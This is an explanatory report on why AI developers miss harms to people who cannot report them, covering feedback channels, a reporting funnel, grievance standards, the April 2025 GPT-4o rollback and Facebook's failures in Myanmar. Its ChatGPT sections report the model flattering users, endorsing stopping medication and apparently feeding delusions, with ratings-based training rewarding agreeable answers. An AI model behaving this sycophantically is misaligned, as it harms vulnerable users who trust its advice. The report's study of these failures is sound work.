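# AI harms to people who cannot report them to developers

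## How developers learn about harm, and whom they do not hear from

AI systems can harm people in ways their developers did not foresee, and developers have to learn about these harms before they can fix them. They learn about most of them from users, records of how people use the system, and the press. These sources miss some of the people harmed, who may write in a language that no one at the company reads, or may never have used the system and not know who made it. Developers therefore cannot tell from a lack of complaints whether anyone is being harmed.

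Testing before release does not remove the problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers run most such tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. The study drew on 87 papers and three workshops, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outsiders. Everyone seemed to agree that developers should keep monitoring a system after release, but there was much less agreement on how to do it.

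AI in this sense includes the models that rank and moderate social media posts, as well as chatbots and image generators. Several of the best documented cases concern Facebook, where machine-learning models order each person's feed by predicting which posts that person will react to. Other models pick out posts that seem to break the rules and either remove them or pass them to a human reviewer. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook's owner, Meta, describes deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules and using AI to measure how much rule-breaking content its platforms carry. Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A tenth of a percent of that would still be hundreds of millions of pieces, and the figure leaves out harmful posts that stay up.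 Nobody could check so many decisions by hand, so the company needs some other way to find out where its models go wrong.

### The ordinary feedback loop

A chatbot's developer can start by looking for harm in its conversations. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company uses classifiers, versions of its Claude models that are prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of policy violation during conversations. Finding harmful content or behaviour automatically before anyone reports it is called proactive detection. Human reviewers supplement the automated checks. But a classifier can find only the kinds of violation that someone thought to define, and the conversation record does not show what happens after a user takes the text or picture elsewhere. Rao and colleagues relay a caution from the researchers behind Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations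 in bulk, that they cannot observe the full effects of AI use on society from chat data.

Developers also collect ratings from users. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32 of them. Usually it was a thumb up or down, often followed by a list of preset complaints and a text box. The lists always covered quality (accuracy, relevance, tone), but only some had options for harm, bias or offensive content, and these were not always at the top level of the menu. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to report an imagined fault. Some of those given a serious fault ignored the thumbs, which they saw as only a vote, and looked for a report button or customer support. Some participants doubted that anyone would read what they sent. The people who do respond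 may also be unrepresentative. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected only unhappy users, if anyone, to answer pop-up surveys.

Support requests and formal reports carry more detail but take more effort to send. In the products that Frik and colleagues examined, reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than leaving ordinary feedback, and in some cases far more reading. Developers also offer reporting channels for outsiders. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for finding flaws, and a form for reporting security vulnerabilities. These channels are better suited to specialists who look for flaws than to people who have just been harmed by one.

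Developers also learn about harm from outside their own channels, through the press and social media. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents software that sorts large numbers of public posts about AI by the harm they describe. The paper reports surges of posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, and about grief over AI companions, after certain product releases and platform events. Monitoring posts can be much faster than waiting for newspaper coverage, but it depends on when people choose to disclose what happened to them, and it finds only those who post.

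Developers usually hear about harm from regulators and courts last. A lawsuit can compel a company to answer, which a thumbs-down cannot, but the claimant needs money, a lawyer and some idea of whom to sue. The commentary to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard for company conduct, lists the usual obstacles: claims cost too much, lawyers are hard to find, and many legal systems offer people with small claims no good way to sue together.

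### Four groups outside the loop

All these routes favour people who use the product, or who have an audience or a lawyer, but AI systems also affect other people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal for pooling individual accounts of how AI systems behave, describes every system as having an "affected population". Developers rarely consult the members of that population who are not their customers. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of respondents reported that their system affected people who did not use it, and only 11% had involved such people. Respondents who expected their system to affect non-users were not significantly more likely to involve them than respondents who expected no such effect.

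Some of the people the feedback loop misses do use the product, but nobody at the company reads their language. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot in Hausa how much of a medicine to give her child, is told a dangerous dose, and complains in Hausa through the feedback box. If no one on the product team can read her complaint and the software that sorts feedback handles Hausa badly, it is counted only as another thumbs-down, or not at all. The best-known real case is Myanmar, where Facebook had too few reviewers who knew Burmese. Research on feedback has a similar gap. Frik and colleagues excluded products that were not available in English and tested their own design on fluent English speakers in the United States.

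Even when language is no obstacle, a company may ignore or wrongly reject a valid report. In 2023, according to an internal company document, Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that safety staff then hoped to reduce that share to 75%, or about 75,000 valid reports a week. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters made the figures public in November 2025, in an investigation listed among the winning work in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. It is hard to say whether other companies do better because, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out, no platform publishes how common scams are on it.

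People judged by a deployer's system are even further removed from its developer. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system on people, often one it did not build, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit-scoring system, in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No applicant has the resources to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the system eventually goes out of use without anyone having identified the pattern. Each applicant sees only a refusal from a bank, so any complaint goes to the bank rather than the developer.

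Several firms can stand between a harmed person and the developer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the supply chains behind AI products. Some firms supply computing power, data or models, others combine these, and another offers the result to the public. The consumer often sees little of the firms further up the chain. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that a developer does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and passes the information on, and that privacy promises to business customers may forbid the sharing.

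Finally, some people are harmed by what somebody else does with a system. For example, a man gets a phone call in what sounds like his granddaughter's voice, asking for money, and he pays. The caller made the voice with a cloning tool, but the man has no account with its developer and cannot tell which tool it was. The developer's records show the caller as a customer who got what he wanted and may have left a positive rating. Mengesha and colleagues find that intentional harm of this kind is hard even to estimate, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attempts go unreported.

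A person can belong to more than one of these groups, but each group needs a different remedy. Hiring staff who read Hausa would not help the man on the telephone, nor would a better feedback button help the loan applicant, who never sees one.

### Six filters between a harm and a report

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public incident database, a collection of reported AI harms that its editors compile mostly from news articles, as a funnel with six filters:

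1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: a record of the harm comes into being and survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Biases at the separate stages multiply, so a group that does somewhat worse than another at each stage can be almost absent from the final count.

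The same funnel, with small changes, applies to reports sent to a developer. The table shows an invented example. Group A is 1,000 harmed people who use a product in a language the developer reads. Group B is 10,000 people in a country where the developer has no staff, all of whom a deployer's system has wrongly refused something. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that every complaint the developer logs meets its definition of harm, so the sixth filter removes none.

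| Filter | What has to happen | Group A: pass rate and number left | Group B: pass rate and number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The system harms people | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection | The person notices the harm | 0.9, leaving 900 | 0.9, leaving 9,000 |
| Attribution | The person connects it with an AI system | 0.8, leaving 720 | 0.3, leaving 2,700 |
| Recording | A screenshot, letter or other evidence survives | 0.5, leaving 360 | 0.1, leaving 270 |
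| Disclosure | The person sends a report by a route that leads to the developer | 0.5, leaving 180 | 0.1, leaving 27 |
| Capture | Someone at the developer reads the report and logs it | 0.8, leaving 144 | 0.5, leaving about 14 |
| Scope | The complaint fits what the developer counts as harm | 1, leaving 144 | 1, leaving about 14 |

The reporting rate, the share of harmed people whose reports reach someone able to act, is 14.4% in Group A and a little over 0.1% in Group B. A developer that relies on the complaints it receives sees 144 from Group A and 14 from Group B, and concludes that B's problem is about a tenth the size of A's, when it is ten times as large. The developer cannot work out the true rates from the complaints alone, because people who dropped out before their reports arrived left no complaints to count. Mengesha and colleagues list this mistake, treating sparse or missing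 data as an absence of harm, as one of four basic problems with raw incident counts.

The arithmetic also gives some idea of where a repair would help. If the developer read every report that arrived from Group B, the group's count would rise from 14 to 27, still far below Group A's 144. If half of Group B's reports were still lost on arrival, but its members became as likely as those in Group A to keep evidence and send it in, the count would rise to about 340, well above Group A's. Other numbers would give a different answer. For Meta's scam reports, the weak filter was capture, at 4%, so handling every valid report would have multiplied the number of useful reports by 25.

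### What a working complaints procedure looks like

People who report a harm also want something done about it. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI harms, using a language model to classify the responses and checking a sample by hand. Those responsible communicated about the incident in some form in 51% of cases. Any kind of remedy followed in 15%, compensation in 6%, and the end of the product or feature in 4%. Most of these incidents had reached the news, so harms that nobody wrote about probably received no better response. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four things a response can include: recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening.

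The UN Guiding Principles are the usual standard for complaint procedures. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, according to Shift, an organisation that promotes them. They create no legal duties by themselves. Principle 29 calls on companies to set up or join grievance mechanisms, procedures through which people can complain and obtain a remedy, for "individuals and communities who may be adversely impacted". That wording covers the loan applicant and the man with the telephone call as well as the customer. A complaint need not allege a human rights abuse, and companies are supposed to look for patterns in complaints as well as settle them. The UN human rights office has since applied the idea to technology firms in OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021).

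Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for an effective mechanism, which grew out of the five pilot projects in Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms*. In plain terms, a mechanism should be:

- legitimate: the people it is for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness;
- accessible: those people know that it exists and get help with barriers such as language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal;
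- predictable: they know the steps, roughly how long each takes, and what can come of it;
- equitable: they can get the information, advice and expertise to argue their case on fair terms;
- transparent: they hear how their complaint is going, and outsiders can see how well the mechanism performs;
- rights-compatible: the outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights;
- a source of continuous learning: those who run it look for patterns and change what caused them;
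- based on engagement and dialogue: the company consults affected people about the design and seeks agreed solutions with them.

The last criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. The UN commentary explains that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, so an independent third party should decide if dialogue fails. A thumbs-down button contributes to continuous learning but does little to meet the other criteria. On its own, it gives the sender no timetable, no news of progress and no remedy.

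## ChatGPT in April 2025: a fault reported within days

Ordinary feedback can work quickly when a fault reaches many users at once. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Users complained publicly, and by the following Tuesday OpenAI had restored the previous version.

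According to OpenAI's second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The change reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

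### Ratings as a training signal

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons probably helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' ratings from the buttons.

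An example with invented numbers shows how such a change can affect training. A user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful. A cautious answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected user rating, while a congratulatory answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the cautious answer has the higher total, 0.85 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the congratulatory answer has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards congratulating the user.

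OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not blame user ratings alone, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A rating records how someone feels just after reading an answer, but a person who follows bad advice may not discover the mistake for weeks.

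Users' preference for agreeable answers also hid the fault before release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the positive response from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

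### Why the complaints got through

Public posts exposed the fault after ratings had failed to, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* offers an explanation. The fault seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, so anyone could produce an example. Some examples were funny, and others were alarming, such as answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) gave a crude count of how many people endorsed similar complaints, and thousands of endorsements are hard to dismiss as a fluke. The press was interested too, and on 30 April the programmer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem (Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

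Likes are a poor measure of severity, because a good joke can get more of them than a serious warning. It is also unclear how much they mattered here, because OpenAI says its staff monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but not which of these led it to act. The fault was also unusually easy to fix, because the company still had the old version and could switch back to it.

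At about the same time, Reddit threads were describing a worse problem, severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". Many had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. *Rolling Stone* covered the threads in May 2025 and the *New York Times* described similar cases in June, but OpenAI made no comparable response at the time. The obvious reason is that no quick rollback would have solved the problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* speculates that the form of the complaints also mattered. Reddit threads and magazine features are long stories about individuals, which are less persuasive evidence of a fault in the system than thousands of similar posts.

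Someone with the delusion that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic truth is unlikely to report the response as a fault, and may give it a thumbs-up. A partner or parent is more likely to see that something is wrong, but may have no access to the conversation or its feedback buttons.

Counting the Reddit posts could have given an earlier warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, with the upturn starting around GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers then ran a monitoring method over the posts in date order. The method raises an alert when a chosen topic becomes significantly more common, and it would have flagged therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

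That alert would have shown growing use rather than harm, and about a fifth of the therapy posts described ChatGPT's good effects. Somebody would also have had to choose therapy as a topic to watch. The method never raised an alert when the researchers used a description of the topic learned from the forum's first 16 weeks. OpenAI was at least partly aware of the risk, since its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had a section on emotional reliance.

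### What OpenAI has done since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases for behavioural faults even when users' ratings looked good. It also planned early trials with volunteers and promised to announce small updates as well as large ones. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI rolled back another model, o4-mini, in June 2025 because the rate of content flags had risen.

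In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts from the following week that complained about the change, and at least 30.5% of them involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI's economists had estimated that such uses made up only 1.9% of messages. This suggests that a use can matter a great deal to people even when it makes up a small share of traffic.

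Later measures were aimed at users in crisis. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a "trusted contact" feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to contact. The feature has since launched, but Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis may struggle to set it up. It also does little for a worried relative whom the user has not named. In September 2026, OpenAI released a public test of how models handle realistic mental health conversations, built with more than 80 licensed experts (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

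### Searching conversations for harm

For proactive detection, Anthropic uses its classifiers and Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then gives each group a title and a description, and sorts the groups into broader categories. Analysts normally see only these descriptions, and Clio drops any group that comes from too few accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes that minimum and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to the accounts behind it.

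Clio is cheap, at roughly $49 per 100,000 conversations, and nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. In one case it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Clio is much less useful for rare events, because it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it cannot prove a harmful pattern is absent.

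In October 2025, OpenAI took the opposite approach and started from harms it had already defined. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it wrote detailed descriptions of the signs of crisis, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how often those signs appeared in real use. The last column of the table applies these estimated rates to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026.

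| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the estimates are rough because the events are so rare. At the rate in the table, a million messages would include about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of these and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

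Even so, the estimates suggest that the problem is far larger than news reports indicate. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, six of them about individual people. The database entries and OpenAI's estimates count different things, since a user can show signs of crisis and still get a good answer, but hardly any of the conversations in OpenAI's estimates would have become news stories.

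Anthropic's more recent work combines the two approaches. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses models to classify Claude conversations by their potential to disempower the user, then groups descriptions of the behaviour to find what the cases have in common. The initial screening step misses roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of this potential.

People still have to act on what these systems find. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

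Monitoring of this kind also covers only the conversation itself. Futurism's *By the Numbers* mentions a man who allegedly murdered his mother after ChatGPT had helped convince him that she was part of a conspiracy to spy on him. A classifier might have detected his suspicions, but it could not have observed any danger to her. Relatives may know even less than the company does. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her family did not know about the conversations, so they could not have reported them.

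People judged by a deployer's system are also largely missing from the published figures. Tamkin and colleagues' results exclude Anthropic's business customers, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans.

### If the fault had appeared only in Amharic

The April fault might have gone very differently if it had appeared only in Amharic, a language spoken by tens of millions of people, mostly in Ethiopia. A fault limited to one language is conceivable because models do not behave equally well in every language. Users could still have noticed the flattery, known that it came from ChatGPT and taken screenshots, and some would have complained. The filter most likely to have failed is capture, the developer's recording of those complaints.

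Ratings from Amharic conversations would have barely changed the average. If one rating in a thousand had come from an Amharic conversation, and approval in Amharic had fallen from 80% to 60%, overall approval would have dropped by only 0.02 percentage points. Approval might even have risen, since people tend to like agreeable answers. Public complaints would have received likes from other Amharic speakers, but OpenAI's staff and the journalists who pursued the story in April would have been much less likely to see or understand them.

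A tool like Clio could help, because it does not depend on complaints and can sort conversations by language. But Tamkin and colleagues tested its accuracy in 15 languages that did not include Amharic. It scored above 92% in all 15, but Claude had written the test conversations, which may be easier to sort than real ones. An analyst would also have to group conversations by the right feature. Grouping them by what users want would put a flattering answer about someone's business plan in the same group as an honest one.

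The simplest precaution would be to break the ratings down by language. A fall from 80% to 60% among Amharic speakers would then be obvious if enough of them used the buttons, but OpenAI would still need someone who could read the conversations to find out why.

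## Myanmar, 2012–2018: Facebook without enough reviewers or an emergency contact

Myanmar is the closest real case to the imagined fault in Amharic. Most of Facebook's users there wrote in Burmese, which almost nobody at the company could read. But here activists, researchers and government officials did reach Facebook's staff, and told them from 2012 onwards that posts on the platform were stirring up violence against Muslims. In 2017, when the military drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country, local groups still had no emergency procedure for reaching the company.

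### The Rohingya and the arrival of Facebook

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a country where almost nine in ten people are Buddhist. Successive governments have treated them as foreigners. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes how citizenship rules built around a list of "national races" left most of them effectively stateless. They needed official permission to marry or to travel between villages. Violence in 2012 killed 192 people by the government's count, probably an underestimate, and displaced more than 140,000, most of them Rohingya.

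On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve members of the security forces. Within hours the military began what it called "clearance operations" against the whole Rohingya population of northern Rakhine. Soldiers shot villagers, raped women and girls on a massive scale and burned people in their homes. The UN mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. At least 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, and within a year nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. The mission concluded that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide.

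Facebook had become Myanmar's main source of news only a few years earlier. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), about 1% of the population used the internet in 2012. The government opened the telephone market to competition the next year, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies then let their customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in a country of some 50 million people. Many of those users visited no other site, so they were unlikely to see a false rumour on Facebook contradicted elsewhere online.

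### The warnings of 2012 to 2015

*Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), by the Myanmar Internet Project, is the fullest account of the warnings. The activists who wrote it gave many of those warnings and are hardly neutral, but Reuters interviewed several of them and read some of their messages to Facebook. Facebook has not disputed the main point. Mia Garlick, its policy director for Asia and the Pacific, told Reuters in 2018 that the company had been "too slow to respond".

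| Date | Who gave the warning, and how | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the Myanmar technology group MIDO, in person at conferences in Baku and Bali, then by email | Facebook policy executives, including the director of global public policy | Nobody answered the emails, which asked how to get posts reviewed and how to escalate emergencies |
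| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary film-maker, at Facebook's headquarters | Elliot Schrage, vice president of communications and public policy | Schrage referred her to a project for spreading internet access and to a team that worked on bullying |
| March to December 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher, and local activists, through calls and a private Facebook group | Garlick and other staff | Facebook removed a page that called for the genocide of Muslims, and translated its reporting tool into Burmese |
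| July 2014 | Myanmar's government, through the consultant Chris Tun | Nobody at first; later, Facebook officials | Facebook agreed to take reports of false news by email |
| March 2015 | Schissler, in a talk at headquarters | More than a dozen employees | One employee asked whether genocide was possible, and Schissler said yes |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, in a talk at headquarters | About a dozen employees in the room and others by video | Madden expected action, and later said that Facebook did not take the necessary steps |

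The government sought help in July 2014 after riots in Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. A false story that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman had spread on Facebook and elsewhere. One Buddhist and one Muslim died in the fighting. When Tun could not reach Facebook, the government temporarily blocked the site. The email arrangement that followed was of limited use because Facebook could not read Burmese and officials had to translate their reports into English.

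Activists repeatedly told Facebook that organised groups with political aims were responsible for much of the hatred. The best known was Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement with hundreds of thousands of members. Facebook chose to treat the hatred as a problem of user behaviour. It translated its rules, paid for videos about online conduct and told the activists that people were not reporting enough.

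That last complaint was unfair, because Facebook's own system discouraged reports. The Burmese reporting tool was ready by the end of 2014, but the company had too few staff to read the reports. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, only a small fraction reached a reviewer. The system often closed the rest with a notice that the post did not break the rules. Users thought someone had read their report and disagreed, and many stopped reporting. As a result, Facebook received fewer reports from Myanmar than the amount of hateful content warranted, and it blamed the users.

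### June and September 2017

By 2016 several local groups had direct contacts at Facebook, an informal forerunner of Meta's Trusted Partner programme. The groups sent them urgent cases by email, Messenger, WhatsApp or Skype. Facebook managed Myanmar from Australia, where staff were asleep when most of these messages arrived. When staff acted, they usually removed the reported post but left identical ones up. The groups asked for more contacts, a proper procedure for emergencies, and someone who knew the language and could make decisions.

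They raised this again in June 2017, when the manager in charge of escalations visited Yangon. He advised them to send each case through the ordinary reporting tool as well, where he said reviews took six hours on average. The groups later found a median of about 48 hours in their own data, counting only reports that someone had reviewed. Both figures cannot be right for the same reports, because if half took at least 48 hours, the average would be at least 24 hours even if the rest were reviewed instantly.

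The clearance operations began about two months later. In early September, while they were under way, two chain messages spread through Facebook Messenger. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg*, one warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would attack the same day. If people who read one message prepared for violence, their preparations could make the other message look true.

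On Saturday 9 September Victoire Rio, who worked at Phandeeyar, emailed Facebook that the messages could set off violence across the country. They had already been spreading for three days. Messenger had no report function in Myanmar, so recipients could not alert the company themselves. The warning reached Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, more than four days after the first messages. By then the messages had reached thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and had caused at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed. Rio barely got a reply, and learned only in December that Zuckerberg had heard of her warning.

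The following April, Zuckerberg told the news site Vox that the episode was a success for Facebook's systems, which he said had detected the messages. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) answered in an open letter dated 5 April: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." They wrote that they had got through to Facebook because one of them spoke confident English and knew senior people at the company. They wanted Facebook's engineers to trace repeat offenders and find duplicate posts, and complained that they had dealt almost entirely with its policy staff. Seven months after the messages, Facebook had not told them what had happened or what it would do differently.

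Zuckerberg replied the next day from his personal email address. *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology* (Roose and Mozur, 2018) printed the full text. He apologised for not being clear about the groups' role, and wrote that Facebook had added dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers, had formed a product team for Myanmar, and was making Messenger conversations easier to report. The email did not offer an emergency contact. The groups wrote back asking how many reviewers there were and how long Facebook took on average to answer a report. Phandeeyar's chief executive, Jes Petersen, calculated that Myanmar would need about 800 reviewers to match Germany, where Facebook had about 1,200 and the law required careful moderation.

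### The UN mission's own reports

Facebook's ordinary reporting tool worked no better for the UN investigators than it did for local users. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) quotes their account of a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor for supposedly cooperating with the UN mission. Users shared or reposted it more than 1,000 times, and several commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break its rules. The mission also emailed an official Facebook address and got no answer.

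The post came down several weeks later, after the mission found a contact at Facebook who could help. Months afterwards, at least 16 copies were still circulating. By then the man had received death threats, and people had threatened his family too.

Few people could have made a better report than the mission, which understood the language and the danger, had evidence, and persisted after each rejection. In terms of the six filters, every step up to disclosure worked, but the process failed at capture, when the reports reached Facebook. An ordinary villager facing the same threats would have had little chance of succeeding.

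### Why the reports failed

The simplest cause was a shortage of reviewers who knew Burmese. Reuters found that Facebook had one in 2014, who was a contractor in Dublin. It had two in early 2015 and about four later that year, or one for every 1.8 million active users in Myanmar. Facebook had outsourced much of its reviewing in Asia to the consulting firm Accenture, whose Manila office received posts from Myanmar but at first had no Burmese speakers. A former worker there recalled telling Facebook, when a possible case of hate speech came up, that they did not know the language.

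Burmese-speaking reviewers could not have covered every language used in Myanmar. Ethnic groups other than the majority Bamar make up about a third of the population, and many have their own languages. The published counts of reviewers included only Burmese speakers, and in 2022 the Myanmar Internet Project was still asking platforms to build classifiers for minority languages.

Software could not make up for the lack of staff. Facebook had no Burmese classifier in 2016, and when it tried to find hateful posts with a list of slurs in early 2017, it had difficulty, partly because many people in Myanmar typed in a font called Zawgyi. Computers store each character as a number, and Zawgyi assigns some of those numbers to different Burmese characters than Unicode, the international standard, does. Zawgyi also allows several sequences of numbers for what looks like the same word on screen. A program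 searching for a slur in Unicode could therefore miss it in Zawgyi. Facebook's translation software also did badly. Reuters found a post urging people to kill every Muslim they saw, which the software translated as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

Some reports failed because of how the reporting tool worked, not because of language. In 2014 activists reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor. Facebook refused to remove it, and after six weeks of complaints an employee explained that the reviewer had seen only the photograph and not the words above it. Anyone who opened the picture and pressed "report post" sent only the picture for review. Facebook kept that label until mid-2020, although changing it would have taken very little effort. The Myanmar Internet Project estimates that the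 label misdirected hundreds of thousands of reports worldwide.

Facebook's rules also caused problems. Its staff decided that posts telling Buddhists to take up bamboo sticks and attack a Muslim conference were not a credible threat. The rules allowed false stories to stay online with less prominence, even a forged poster in which Muslims supposedly announced that they would kill people of other faiths. Facebook applied the same rules everywhere and feared that an exception for Myanmar would restrict speech in other countries.

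Facebook's ranking system could help hateful posts reach more people because it favoured posts likely to get reactions, and angry or frightening posts get many. In 2014 the activists' "flower speech" campaign, which Facebook publicly praised, produced digital stickers that users could post under hateful messages in protest. The ranking system gave stickers a lot of weight, so the protests pushed the messages further up people's feeds.

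Instant Articles, a programme that let web publishers earn money from their readers on Facebook, made the problem worse after Facebook brought it to Myanmar in April 2016. Within months hundreds of new sites were competing for clicks, many with sensational stories about the conflict. One page with about a million followers asked readers to like a post if they agreed that the army should keep firing and "kill them all".

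### What the investigations concluded

In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media, by which he meant Facebook, had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, Time reported. The mission was more careful in its written report that September. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. The mission did not say how far posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent study of this. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

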